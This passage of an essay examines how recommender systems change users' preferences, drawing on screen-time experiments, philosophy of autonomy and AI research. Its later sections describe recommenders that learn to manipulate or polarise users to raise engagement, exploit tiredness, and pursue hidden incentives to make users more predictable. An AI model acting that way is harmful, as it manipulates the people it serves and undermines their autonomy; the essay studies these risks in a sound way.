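Some behaviour, however, is more informative than a pause. Epstein and colleagues compared the values users said they held with the values expressed in posts they engaged with. The correlation (on a scale from −1 to 1) was 0.25 among Democrats and 0.22 among Republicans for likes, 0.41 and 0.28 for reposts, and close to zero (−0.07 and 0.06) for replies. These figures are based on 961 actions by 149 people, and a stated value is not the same as a second-order desire. But they suggest that, without asking users anything, a platform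 could narrow the gap a little by learning more from reposts and less from replies.

People also act to restrain themselves. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set a daily limit for each of their other apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users who reached a limit couldn't immediately override it.

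Nobody paid participants to set limits, yet 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits into the final weeks. Time on social media, web browsers and YouTube fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limit-setting tool.

A person who expected to be happy with their later choices would have little reason to pay for a limit that blocks them. In Frankfurt's terms, setting a limit looks like a second-order volition, a wish that a certain desire not determine what one does tonight, but it doesn't show that the person wants to stop having the desire. Ben might limit himself to ten minutes of outrage clips and still look forward to them all day. Allcott and colleagues claim only that people consume more than they would have chosen in advance.

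Another part of the experiment measured habit. For three weeks, Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use of these apps. The group used them 56 minutes less a day during that time, and still used them 12 minutes less a day in the fourth to sixth weeks after the payments stopped. So present use appears to increase later use, much as Ana's listening may have strengthened her taste for jazz.

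In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), the same economists note that habit formation need not make people worse off, since it may reflect learning or investment that benefits them. It does harm when it combines with a self-control problem, as it does for Ben. Carla has formed a habit she wanted.

The brief also shows how much people differ. About 42% of participants wanted no change in the time they spent on their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. In the economists' model, self-control problems account for 31% of use on average, but for less than ten minutes a day among 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes among 13%. Participants chose to take part, and the experiment ran in 2020, before short videos became so common, so the exact proportions may not hold today. Even so, a company that treated every heavy user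 as another Ben would be wrong about many of them.

### Ranking by what people say they want

In their audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues also asked users what they wanted to see. In February 2023, 806 users each looked at ten posts from the engagement-based feed and ten from the chronological one, mixed together, and said for each post whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. The users did not prefer the political posts that the engagement ranking had selected.

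The team then built a third feed for each user from the posts that person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility to the out-group. It may also have contained more posts that agreed with the user's side, a possible drawback that the researchers think needs more study.

The survey question was about the feed, though, while a meta-preference is about one's own preferences. Ben might say no to outrage clips because he wants to stop enjoying them, while someone else might say no because they find them dull. By June, Dev would say yes to hostile posts, and a feed built from his answers would keep showing them to him. Replacing clicks with stated preferences would therefore help Ben but not Dev.

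### Learning about oneself from a feed

The other half of Brown's argument is more favourable to recommenders. To act on desires they endorse, people have to know what those desires are. They learn this partly from others, and a feed can also help. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. Brown also imagines Hao, who knows he is bisexual but has given it little thought during a long marriage to a woman. He notices how much of his feed is aimed at LGBTQ+ people and begins to want to explore that side of himself. Neither began with a second-order desire that the system could have asked about.

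In *Listening to algorithms*, Doyle (2024) worries that there is something wrong with handing over inquiry into one's own mind to an algorithm. His example is a health band that infers its wearer's emotions from their tone of voice. It would be odd for someone to say they are angry on the basis of the band's reading. Like an insurer's predictions, the band's inferences are based on how similar people behave, and Doyle compares this to finding someone guilty because of the group they belong to. He argues that because what people believe, want and intend is up to them, anyone who defers to the algorithm gives up the job of making up their own mind.

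Brown replies that House and Hao did not defer. The feed raised a question, and they answered it themselves. As Brown points out, Doyle restricts his argument to pure deference, in which someone takes the output at face value instead of weighing it with their other evidence. Brown also thinks it can be rational to learn from similar people, as when someone deciding whether to have a child asks how people like them have found parenthood. (L. A. Paul and Pettigrew disagree about that example.)

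This reply seems right about House, but deference comes in degrees, and a feed can help produce the desire it appears to reveal. Suppose Ana notices the jazz clips in March and concludes that the app must be showing them because she loves jazz. She may then listen more attentively and come to love jazz by June. Brown accepts that people partly create their second-order desires, so he can call this self-creation, but that makes it harder to say what would count as a mistake.

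Brown describes a user, Farah, who makes a clear mistake. She considers herself a progressive Muslim but keeps seeing content aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like one, so she limits contact with her conservative relatives. But the system may have chosen the content because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London where many Muslims live. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain what "users like you" means, and in particular whether it refers to similar behaviour or a similar location. He concedes that nobody yet has the technical means to explain the most sophisticated systems in this way.

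### Ways of asking

Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict users' answers to survey questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to stay. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, so the models that predict their answers have less data to learn from.

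A question about a meta-preference would need to be more personal. An app might tell Ben that he now watches outrage clips most nights and ask whether he is glad that he enjoys them. It could ask Carla the same question about running, and she would answer differently.

Ashton and Franklin propose showing users what the system has inferred about them. If it has learned that someone likes 1970s musicals, that person can say whether this fits their broader preferences, and if not, the system can treat the viewing as an anomaly. This would have helped the person who played sad songs for two weeks after a break-up. But people may accept a description because the system offers it, just as viewers in experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues moved their ratings towards the predictions they had seen.

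Sliders give users finer control. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, built an interactive mock-up styled on TikTok, in which people could raise or lower the influence of five kinds of data:

- demographics
- search history
- interactions such as clicks and watching time
- interests they had chosen explicitly
- social connections

Another setting let users favour recent or long-term behaviour, and a "data diary" listed how their actions had changed what they were shown. Ben could turn down the slider for interactions and turn up the one for chosen interests. But he would first have to work out that his late-night watching counted as an interaction, because the sliders control which data the system uses and don't let him specify what he is trying to become.

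He could say that more easily in words. Brown discusses conversational recommenders, which let people describe what they want, and AI assistants that would find content for people so they don't have to open a social media app. Carla could ask for help getting into running and say she doesn't want to see anything about weight. Wu and colleagues caution that conversation takes sustained effort and suits a search for a particular item better than casual browsing.

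Too much control could also prevent discoveries. Brown points out that if House had specified everything she wanted to hear, she would probably never have come across the sapphic playlist. He suggests that a system could tell users which group's tastes their behaviour resembles and ask whether they want more of what that group watches.

### How many people use the controls

Many people ignore the controls they already have. Brown quotes a 2022 review, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, which found that many users "simply don't see the value in engaging with them". He says this applies to existing controls, such as a button for seeing fewer posts of one kind, and may not apply to more ambitious ones. People may also have good reason to ignore the existing ones, since Milli and colleagues cite studies in which users struggled to make their recommendations match what they said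 they wanted, even with controls.

Wu and colleagues had nineteen people walk through their mock-up and discuss it in interviews, and concluded that users want to actively influence what they see. The study cannot show how many people would use better controls, because someone who likes a slider when a researcher demonstrates it may not look for it in the settings after a long day.

The screen-time experiment offers better evidence, and it shows that people's use of a control depends heavily on how it is presented to them. According to Allcott and colleagues, nearly a quarter of participants in the first survey said they were interested in setting limits on their apps. Of the participants who later received the tool, 89% used it. The surveys had guided them through setting limits that matched the screen time they considered ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the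 tool would have had smaller effects. If so, low use of a setting three menus deep is weak evidence that people are content with their feeds.

But the guided set-up may also have encouraged some people to adopt an aim they had barely considered before. Asking wantons about their second-order desires may create some of the desires that the survey records.

### Flattering answers

When people say what they want to want, they may be describing how they would like others to see them. Someone can ask for documentaries, get them, and still watch something else. Partly for this reason, economists have usually trusted what people do over what they say.

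The screen-time results partly address this doubt, because participants in that experiment gave up money and some freedom, while a flattering answer requires no sacrifice. But the results cover only the wish to use an app less, which is unusually easy to back with a commitment. A company could test tastes in a similar way by letting Ben switch to a feed based on his stated ideals for a month. If he kept it, that would be some evidence that he meant them. If he switched back after two nights, he might have been posing, or he might have been sincere but weak-willed, which is the problem he wanted help with.

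An ideal can also be sincere without mattering much to the person. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strongly held first-order preference. Ben may vaguely wish he enjoyed poetry, but this is no reason to take away the music he loves. An assessor therefore has to ask how much people care about an ideal as well as what it is. Comparing the strength of a wish with that of a pleasure is not easy.

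### When the meta-preference shifts too

Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change the preferences with the user's approval. They say nobody knows how easy this would be. Dev may have come to approve of his own contempt in this way.

Philosophers discuss the same difficulty outside recommender systems. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy, ethical* describes a woman whose upbringing taught her that women ought to be subordinate to men. On reflection, she thinks her life is good and approves of her submissiveness, so what she wants matches what she wants to want. Many people would still doubt that her values are fully her own.

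Frankfurt's approach gives them little support. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains, on a strict version of such views, people govern themselves as long as they act on motives that fit their higher-order attitudes, whatever those attitudes are and wherever they came from. A defender can say that everyone's ideals come from somewhere, usually from parents and neighbours they didn't choose, so an outside origin can't by itself discredit an ideal.

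Other philosophers require more than agreement between the levels. In one group of theories, people govern themselves only if they can assess their motives against everything else they believe and want, and adjust them to fit. An indoctrinated person who can no longer question their attitudes fails this condition, however content they are. The assessor would then ask whether Dev could still change his mind if he met members of the out-group or learned that some of the posts were false. Dev would probably say that he could, but the assessor would need evidence of how his feed had affected his ability to reconsider.

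### Going up another level

If a second-order desire can be faulty, a third-order desire might be needed to check it, and then a fourth to check the third. Frankfurt at first answered that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one of their desires. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that stopping there is arbitrary. According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure".

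He eventually appealed to *satisfaction*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of restlessness or resistance towards one's motives. This can stop the regress, because being satisfied doesn't require a further desire. But satisfaction has the same weakness as the regret test, because Dev feels no resistance to his contempt.

Few users have views at the third level, so an assessor can usually stop at the second. When people do have such views, they can be useful. Franklin and colleagues suggest that the common wish for one's ethical views to be consistent is a third-order preference. If Dev has that wish, the assessor could ask how his contempt fits with his belief that nobody should suffer for what a stranger did, and he might find that the two conflict.

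### When the lower desire is the better guide

None of this explains why the higher-order desire should take priority. It is another desire of the same person, and being about a desire doesn't obviously give it authority. Watson instead identified a person's own point of view with their judgements about what is worth doing. This explains why Ben's considered opinion of the clips counts for more than his craving at midnight, but it also makes the test depend on whether his judgements are good.

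Suppose a man grew up learning to be ashamed of his attraction to other men. He enjoys gay romances but wishes he didn't, so they are a guilty pleasure, in the same cell as Ben's outrage clips. A recommender that acted on his wish would hide the romances, and he might never get the chance Hao had to reconsider. Watson's version has the same problem if the man sincerely judges his attraction to be wrong.

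An assessor might try to correct such judgements by asking what the man would want if he were calm, well informed and free from pressure. Franklin and colleagues reply that preferring these conditions is itself a meta-preference about how one should decide. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, so they may not accept a judgement based on what they would want when calm.

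A more modest approach treats a conflict between the levels as a reason to ask more questions, and lets the person change their answer at any time. Ben might explain that the clips cost him sleep and make him less fair to strangers. The other man might say only that such feelings are shameful, and become less sure when asked why. If he stays sure, the assessor can follow his stated wish or judge his reason to be worse than Ben's, but that judgment goes beyond reporting what the user wants to want.

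## Examining how the change came about

The man who wishes he didn't enjoy gay romances learned his shame as a child, before he could question it. That history seems to count against the wish, even if he now holds it sincerely. Some philosophers and AI researchers judge preference changes this way, by how a person came to want something rather than by what they want. The approach is worth trying on Dev in particular, because he is comfortable with his contempt, and further questions about his present attitudes may reveal nothing wrong.

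### Learning where a preference came from

In the early 1990s, the philosopher John Christman proposed a historical account of autonomy, in which a desire is a person's own if they did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had they been paying attention. They must also have been able to reflect clearly, so the desire doesn't count as their own if they failed to resist only because something, such as hypnosis or the process itself, had impaired their judgement. Christman later revised the test slightly, asking whether a person who reflected on the desire's history would feel alienated from it.

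An assessor could apply this by telling users how their tastes arose and asking what they think of those tastes now. Suppose Ana learns that the app recommended jazz to her because people who finish the same pop songs often finish jazz clips too. She would probably find that mildly interesting and keep listening. Ben, however, learns that the app shows him outrage clips mostly after eleven at night, when he is tired and less likely to stop. He would have resisted that if he had noticed it in January.

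Dev's case is harder. Suppose he learns that the app ranked posts about the out-group by how many replies they would provoke, so he saw its worst-behaved members every day and almost never saw the rest. He had assumed their behaviour was typical, so he might start to doubt his contempt. But he might answer that those people exist and that he is glad to know about them. His contempt would then count as his own unless the feed had impaired his judgement. An assessor could easily take his indifference to how the contempt arose as a sign of impairment, but a clear-headed person might be indifferent too.

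The answer also depends on who describes the change. "The app showed you more of what you clicked on" and "the app found out what you couldn't resist" may both accurately describe the same six months. Someone can also object to how a taste arose without wanting to lose it. If Ana learned that a record label had paid for her jazz recommendations, she might be annoyed with the app and still love jazz.

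### A written rule for legitimate change

The AI researcher Nora Ammann distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value change. Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite her on how hard it is to specify which influence is legitimate. They say this is why many of the objectives they compare are meant to avoid influence entirely.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies chatbots, not recommenders. It covers 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during a week in December 2025, and two of the four authors work at Anthropic. A Claude model rated the conversations for several kinds of harm, including a shift in the user's values that the user does not endorse, so the study needed a specification precise enough for a language model to apply.

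The written instructions allow a "yes" for this harm only if the transcript contains concrete evidence that the user took on a value or moral stance from the conversation and later expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal because of the assistant's influence. Unclear cases are rated "unknown". A user who adopts the assistant's view after reflection and feels that it represents their own values has learned something. So has a user who drops a view after finding out that it depended on a factual mistake.

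| Signs of legitimate development | Signs of distortion |
|---|---|
| The user pushes back and reaches a position that feels integrated | The user adopts the assistant's framing wholesale and later rejects it |
| The user describes clarity or relief | The user later describes feeling "talked into" the position |
| The new position fits the user's deeper values | The new position conflicts with the user's feelings, and the user blames the assistant's influence |
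| The user says "I've decided" | The user says "I guess you're right" and later says this wasn't authentic |

The model found no cases of distorted values, but it found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions against the user's values in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues caution that people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. The rule requires regret, so it would also miss a chatbot user who changed as Dev did.

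The signs in the left-hand column are more useful for someone like Dev, since an assessor can look for pushback while the change is happening. But a feed has no transcript, and scrolling past a post barely counts as pushback. An assessor might instead check whether Ana began searching for jazz herself, or whether Dev ever opened a post that defended the out-group.

Approval at the time of the influence is a poor substitute for such evidence. In a separate set of user feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Approval resembles engagement in this respect, though the researchers add that some people may simply like to defer.

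### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Many people would call a preference change undesirable if manipulation produced it. Researchers disagree about what manipulation is, but an assessor can treat each definition as a list of conditions to check. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes an influential definition by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum. It requires the influence to be intentional and hidden, and to target and exploit weaknesses in how the person makes decisions.

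One such weakness is the tendency to continue something because of the time already spent on it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a recommender trained on engagement might therefore steer people into a long video series, which they would keep watching without really enjoying. Tiredness is another, as in Ben's case.

It is less clear what has to be hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks whether it is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the influence was produced. Ben knows that the app's owners want him to keep watching, so the intended outcome is not hidden from him, but the mechanism may be, because he may not know that the app has learned when he is tired. If it were enough that users don't know how a system produces its recommendations, almost every feed would qualify, including the one that introduced Ana to jazz.

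Some accounts don't require manipulation to be hidden. Ashton and Franklin agree with the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar on this, and add that people can be manipulated even when they are aware of it and know how it works. Klenk gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, which can sway even buyers who know what the agent is doing. He also mentions subscriptions that are easy to start and exhausting to cancel. Similarly, Ben could read an article explaining how outrage clips hold people's attention and still watch them that night.

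On the hidden-influence view, the article might end the manipulation without changing the clips or Ben's evenings. Klenk objects that this view shifts the burden onto the victims, who have to get better at spotting tricks while the company carries on as before.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues nevertheless think covertness is probably necessary. They argue that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded, while someone who knows and doesn't assent has been coerced. Once Ben has read the article, he fits neither description. He doesn't assent to the clips in any considered way, but he hasn't been coerced either, because on the definition of coercion they cite, the coercer leaves only one acceptable option, and Ben could close the app.

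*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a middle position, treating covertness as a good but sometimes counterproductive proxy for manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots, still uses the hidden-influence definition. It defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective, and measures its effects by how much the user's beliefs change.

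The two accounts require different evidence. To show that an influence was hidden, an assessor has to find out what users understood, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Under the account that doesn't require concealment, the assessor can look more directly for the exploited weakness. If Ben chooses outrage clips at midnight but not at noon, and still does so after he learns how the feed works, the feed is probably exploiting his tiredness.

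### Systems without intentions

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also require intention. Perhaps nobody at the company intended Ben to lose sleep, and it is doubtful whether a ranking model can intend anything. Carroll, Chan and colleagues propose a definition of intent that makes no claim about minds. Under their definition, a system intends to do something if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how doing it affects some objective.

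They review several ways to make this precise. In one, which comes from Ashton's work and draws on criminal law, a system intends a result when four conditions hold:

- it could have acted differently
- it can observe whether the result occurs
- it foresees that its action will cause the result
- the result benefits it

A long-horizon recommender that predicts how its clips will change Ben's tastes, and gains clicks when they change, could meet all four conditions. A recommender that predicts only Ben's next click would fail the third, because it does not predict how his tastes will change. Such foresight is hard to check, though, because many systems have no explicit model of the world that an outsider could inspect.

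Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest examining behaviour too, by testing whether a system adapts to maintain or increase its influence on a person. Suppose a company trains one copy of its recommender on simulated users whose tastes can change and another on simulated users whose tastes are fixed. If only the first copy learns to show outrage clips to users who don't yet like them, it has probably learned to do so because of how the clips change users. The result would depend on how realistic the simulated users are.

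Including intent in the definition of manipulation rules out accidents, such as a harmful recommendation that a system makes once while trying out random options. It also makes manipulation harder to prove, since researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it is enough. Carroll, Chan and colleagues stress that attributing intent to a system does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

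Klenk avoids the problem by defining manipulation in terms of indifference. Influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and the aim of revealing reasons to the person does not explain the choice of method. "Aim" here can mean the function of a design feature. For example, software might test two page designs and automatically adopt the one with higher sales, which could contain a trick that nobody planned. Klenk's criterion covers that case, as well as a recommender set up to display whatever holds attention.

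However, this criterion seems to count Ana's feed as manipulative too, because the app chose her jazz clips by the same formula as Ben's outrage clips. Klenk acknowledges a similar risk that generative AI systems would count as manipulative by definition. He suggests comparing what a system did with what it would have done if its aim had been to reveal reasons. This comparison could distinguish the two cases. A feed designed to help Ana find out whether jazz was worth her time would probably have played her much of the same jazz, since people discover reasons to like music by hearing it. A feed designed to inform Ben would hardly have shown him strangers shouting at each other every night.

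### Whether the system gains by changing the user

Intentions are hard to establish, but an assessor can often work out whether training rewards a system for changing people. Researchers use *causal influence diagrams* for this. A diagram has points for the system's decisions, for relevant features of the world and for the reward, joined by arrows from causes to effects. A recommender has an incentive to control preferences if the diagram contains a path such as

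recommendation → preferences → later clicks → reward

Carroll and colleagues (2022) conclude that long-horizon training gives a recommender a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. A recommender with this incentive does not necessarily act on it.

A system that predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call the incentive to make users more predictable *present* if doing so would raise the system's performance. The incentive is *revealed* if the system would tend to learn the behaviour, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the system actually behaves that way.

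Researchers have built very simple tests to find out which training methods reveal incentives to influence what a learner will later have to predict. In one, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers and tries to keep its squared error low. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each if the learner ignores its influence on later rounds. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Guessing zero for both then gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. If the learner instead guesses just over 0.5 for the second number every time, its average squared error on that number rises to about 1.25, but it can predict the first number perfectly, so the total falls to about 1.25.

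An ordinary learner doesn't find this incentive, even though it exists. It corrects each guess based on that round's error, so it moves the second guess back towards zero and doesn't account for the guess reducing the next round's error.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*. This method trains several copies of a learner at once, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts their settings. A learner that happens to guess high will have lower errors by the time the learners are compared, so it gets copied. With this method, the learners often failed the test, although their performance was measured the same way as before.

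Another test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its past self. The agent is supposed to maximise only its present reward, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it has learned to give up present reward to get more in later rounds. *Q-learning*, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, sometimes failed tests of this kind even when set to ignore future rewards.

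In a simulated news service, recommenders trained with population-based training caused earlier, faster and larger drift in users' interests than recommenders trained without it. They also changed the mix of users more for the same level of performance. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that some drift would happen anyway, and the finding is only that population-based training increased it.

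Companies may do something similar without calling it training. If a team tests two versions of a ranking model for three months and keeps the one with more watch time, it selects for whatever increased watch time, including any changes in users' tastes. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that repeated retraining and tuning could push systems towards long-term manipulation in this way. An assessor therefore cannot rule out the incentive by reading the code and finding that the model predicts only the next click.

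Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that no learner benefits from changes it caused earlier. The remedy worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) study recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions. They use "user tampering" to mean the possibility that a recommender changes users' opinions as part of a strategy to maximise long-term engagement. In their model, the system observes a record of recent clicks, recommends one or more items, and receives a reward based on the user's response. The model also includes the user's interests, which the system never observes.

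Suppose two students click on the same three articles about student politics, one because of an interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, but they will respond differently to an article about national politics. Their clicks therefore depend on interests the system doesn't record, and its recommendations can affect those interests. Designers cannot remove the system's incentive to influence preferences just by leaving preferences out of the data, because recommendations can still change preferences, which in turn affect clicks.

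Kasirzadeh and Evans then trained a Q-learning recommender on simulated users of political content. It consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations and then show them content that suited their new views, since they responded to that content more reliably. So a standard algorithm can learn to act on the incentive without any built-in information that opinions can change.

The simulation is far smaller than a real platform, and its users change their opinions by a rule the researchers wrote, though the rule is based on a known cause of opinion shift. Experiments are needed to measure how easily real people change, and those on Facebook and X found small effects or none.

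A good system can also have an incentive to change people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention software that chooses the order of maths exercises. Its reward depends on changing what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't change their beliefs. Conversely, a system can manipulate people without an incentive to do so, for instance by imitating manipulative examples in its training data. The incentive test is more useful for deciding which systems to examine than for judging which of their effects are bad.

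### Short and long training horizons

A natural response is to train recommenders only on the next click. Carroll and colleagues (2024) show that this removes some incentives but can create others.

Suppose each session contains one recommendation, and Ben has a 60% chance of clicking on a cookery video. At first he has a 30% chance of clicking on an outrage clip, but after ten sessions of nothing but outrage clips, the chance is 90%. The table shows his expected clicks over training horizons of different lengths.

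| Horizon, in sessions | Cookery throughout | Outrage throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 20 | 12 | 12 |
| 50 | 30 | 39 |

With a horizon of ten sessions or fewer, the system gets no credit for the later clicks that Ben's new taste would bring. With eleven to nineteen sessions, it gets some credit, but not enough to make up for the clicks it lost while changing him. Beyond twenty sessions, changing him gains more clicks than it loses.

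Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for settings where a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after moving to the second. If the average reward per step after the change exceeds the best average without it, then over a long enough horizon, a system that adds up the person's scores at each moment will do best by influencing the person. The gain eventually outweighs the initial loss, as it did with Bob's conversion once the sequence lasted three steps.

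Clickbait works the opposite way. Suppose a misleading headline gets more clicks today but makes the user distrustful in the next session, while an accurate headline restores their trust. The table shows the chance of a click, again with invented numbers.

| Headline | User trusts the feed | User distrusts the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Accurate | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A system that considers only the next click will always choose clickbait, because it gets more clicks in both columns. Over ten sessions, that produces 0.8 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.4 clicks, while accurate headlines would produce 6. A system that plans two sessions ahead would do better. Starting from a trusting user, its best plan is an accurate headline followed by clickbait, which yields 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 clicks, while any plan that starts with clickbait yields at most 1.2. If it replans before every session, it will keep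 choosing the accurate headline.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, according to Carroll and colleagues. Carroll, Chan and colleagues find this ironic, because longer horizons allow slow forms of manipulation that are harder to detect. No single horizon protects against both problems, but knowing the horizon helps an assessor decide what to look for. With a short horizon, the most likely problems are influences that benefit the system immediately. With a long one, the assessor should also check for gradual changes in taste.

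### Removing the reward for shifting preferences

Farquhar and colleagues aim to remove the incentive at any horizon by using path-specific objectives, which score a recommender as if preferences had developed under a default action. They call anything they protect this way a *delicate state*.

In their simplest example, a person stands on a short path beside a river. An agent can take a longer path for a small reward, or push the person into the river and use the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, but an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the person were still in the way. This second agent still responds to its surroundings. In a version where it sometimes acts at random, it occasionally knocks the person into the river by accident and then takes the short path.

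The same can happen with preferences. If the default for Ben is cookery videos, and his taste would not change under that default, an outrage clip scores 0.3 however many he has watched. Cookery scores 0.6, so the system never gains by converting him. But suppose that in January Dev already had a 65% chance of clicking on a hostile post and a 60% chance for a comedy clip. The system would show him hostile posts simply because he clicks on them, and his contempt could grow as a side effect.

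Krueger and colleagues note the same limit when they discuss hidden incentives. Having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to keep them as they are. They often favour having no incentive, because people should remain free to change their minds through good arguments and evidence, although this means that preferences can also change for the worse.

Designers would also have to decide which aspects of a person to treat as delicate, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues doubt this is easy. If an app treated Carla's taste for exercise as delicate, its training could not reward it for helping her become a runner.

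### Unreflective learning and careful mistakes

All these tests examine how someone changed, but many good changes don't involve much reflection. Children learn to share by copying adults and being praised for it, long before they can assess the reasons for sharing. Adults take much of what they know on trust. Klenk argues against the view that manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, because people often accept testimony without consciously deliberating when the source seems credible, and it would be strange to call that manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues add the example of graphic warnings about smoking, which may tell smokers nothing new but still don't seem clearly manipulative.

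Ana's change was of this kind. She heard jazz until she liked it, without pushing back or weighing the arguments. She would fail a test that required active engagement, as would most people who acquired a taste from their parents. Sharma and colleagues address this by listing educational settings among the things that don't count as distorting someone's values. That is sensible for their purpose, but anyone applying the rule must recognise education before examining the signs.

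Christman's test works better, because it requires only that people would not have resisted the process if they had paid attention to it. Most adults who learn how they were taught to share will not object, but a man whose parents taught him to despise their neighbours may not object either. The two cases may differ in whether the process left the person able to reconsider. In Dev's case, an assessor could check whether the feed kept showing him members of the out-group behaving decently, or dropped those posts as soon as he stopped clicking on them.

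Even a process that passes every test can end badly. Dev could instead have used a chronological feed and joined a discussion group that was open about its aim of turning people against the out-group. In this version, he reads its arguments when he is wide awake, checks the facts, pushes back for months and finally says "I've decided". He comes to despise the same people as in the original case, even though nobody hid anything from him or exploited a weakness, no recommender gained from the change, and he is content with how it came about.

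Someone who judges changes by their history can reply that a legitimate change can still be bad. This Dev's contempt developed through a legitimate process, so it is his own and he is responsible for it, and others may still condemn it. That reply is fair, but it means an assessor has to examine the result as well as the process.

A questionable process can also have a good result. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention organ donor forms, where the default option strongly affects registrations because people rarely change it. The default works through inertia rather than reasons, but more donors means more lives saved. They note that one could still object to it for bypassing people's deliberation. An assessor can accept both points by judging the process and the result separately.

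## Judging the result for the user and for others

In the case where Dev joined an open discussion group and thought for months before making up his mind, he developed his contempt legitimately. Anyone who still objects to the change must object to its result, because it is bad either for Dev or for other people.

Results for the user and for others are both hard to measure. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) finds little agreement on how to define well-being, and calls long-term well-being a major open problem for recommenders. Designers would have to choose a definition that suits the setting, measure it in a working product, and optimise for outcomes that take months or years to appear.

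### Pleasure, desire and objective goods

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is good for a person, which may differ from what is morally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three standard theories. Under hedonism, well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, and under desire theories, it is getting what one wants. Under objective list theories, it includes goods such as knowledge and friendship, whose value to a person goes beyond the pleasure they bring or the wants they satisfy. The table shows how the four users' changes would probably be judged under each theory.

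| User | Pleasure | Desire satisfaction | Objective goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Better | Better, if new wants count | Better: she understands more music |
| Ben | Depends on how bad the next day is | Mixed: he gets the clips but not the sleep | Worse: he loses sleep and is less fair to strangers |
| Carla | Better, once running stops hurting | Better: she had wanted this for years | Better: health and achievement |
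| Dev | Unclear: he likes the posts, but anger is unpleasant | Better: he wants the posts and gets them | Worse: he has a distorted picture of the out-group and fewer possible friends |

The hedonist Jeremy Bentham measured an experience by its length and intensity. Suppose an hour of outrage clips gives Ben pleasure at an intensity of 2, and the lost sleep leaves him irritable at −0.5 for six hours the next day. The total is 2 − 3 = −1, so the clips leave him worse off overall. A company that measured enjoyment only while the app was open would record +2.

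The theories can also disagree about real results. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election reported higher well-being and became less polarised, but also followed the news less. A hedonist would probably call that a gain, while someone who values knowledge for its own sake would have to count the lost knowledge against it.

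John Stuart Mill thought some pleasures were better than others by their nature, and that people who had experienced both kinds could tell which. Ana knows both pop and jazz, so she could judge between them under Mill's test. Dev has also lived both with and without his contempt, but he would choose to keep it. The test works only if the judge is competent, and it is unclear whether Dev still is.

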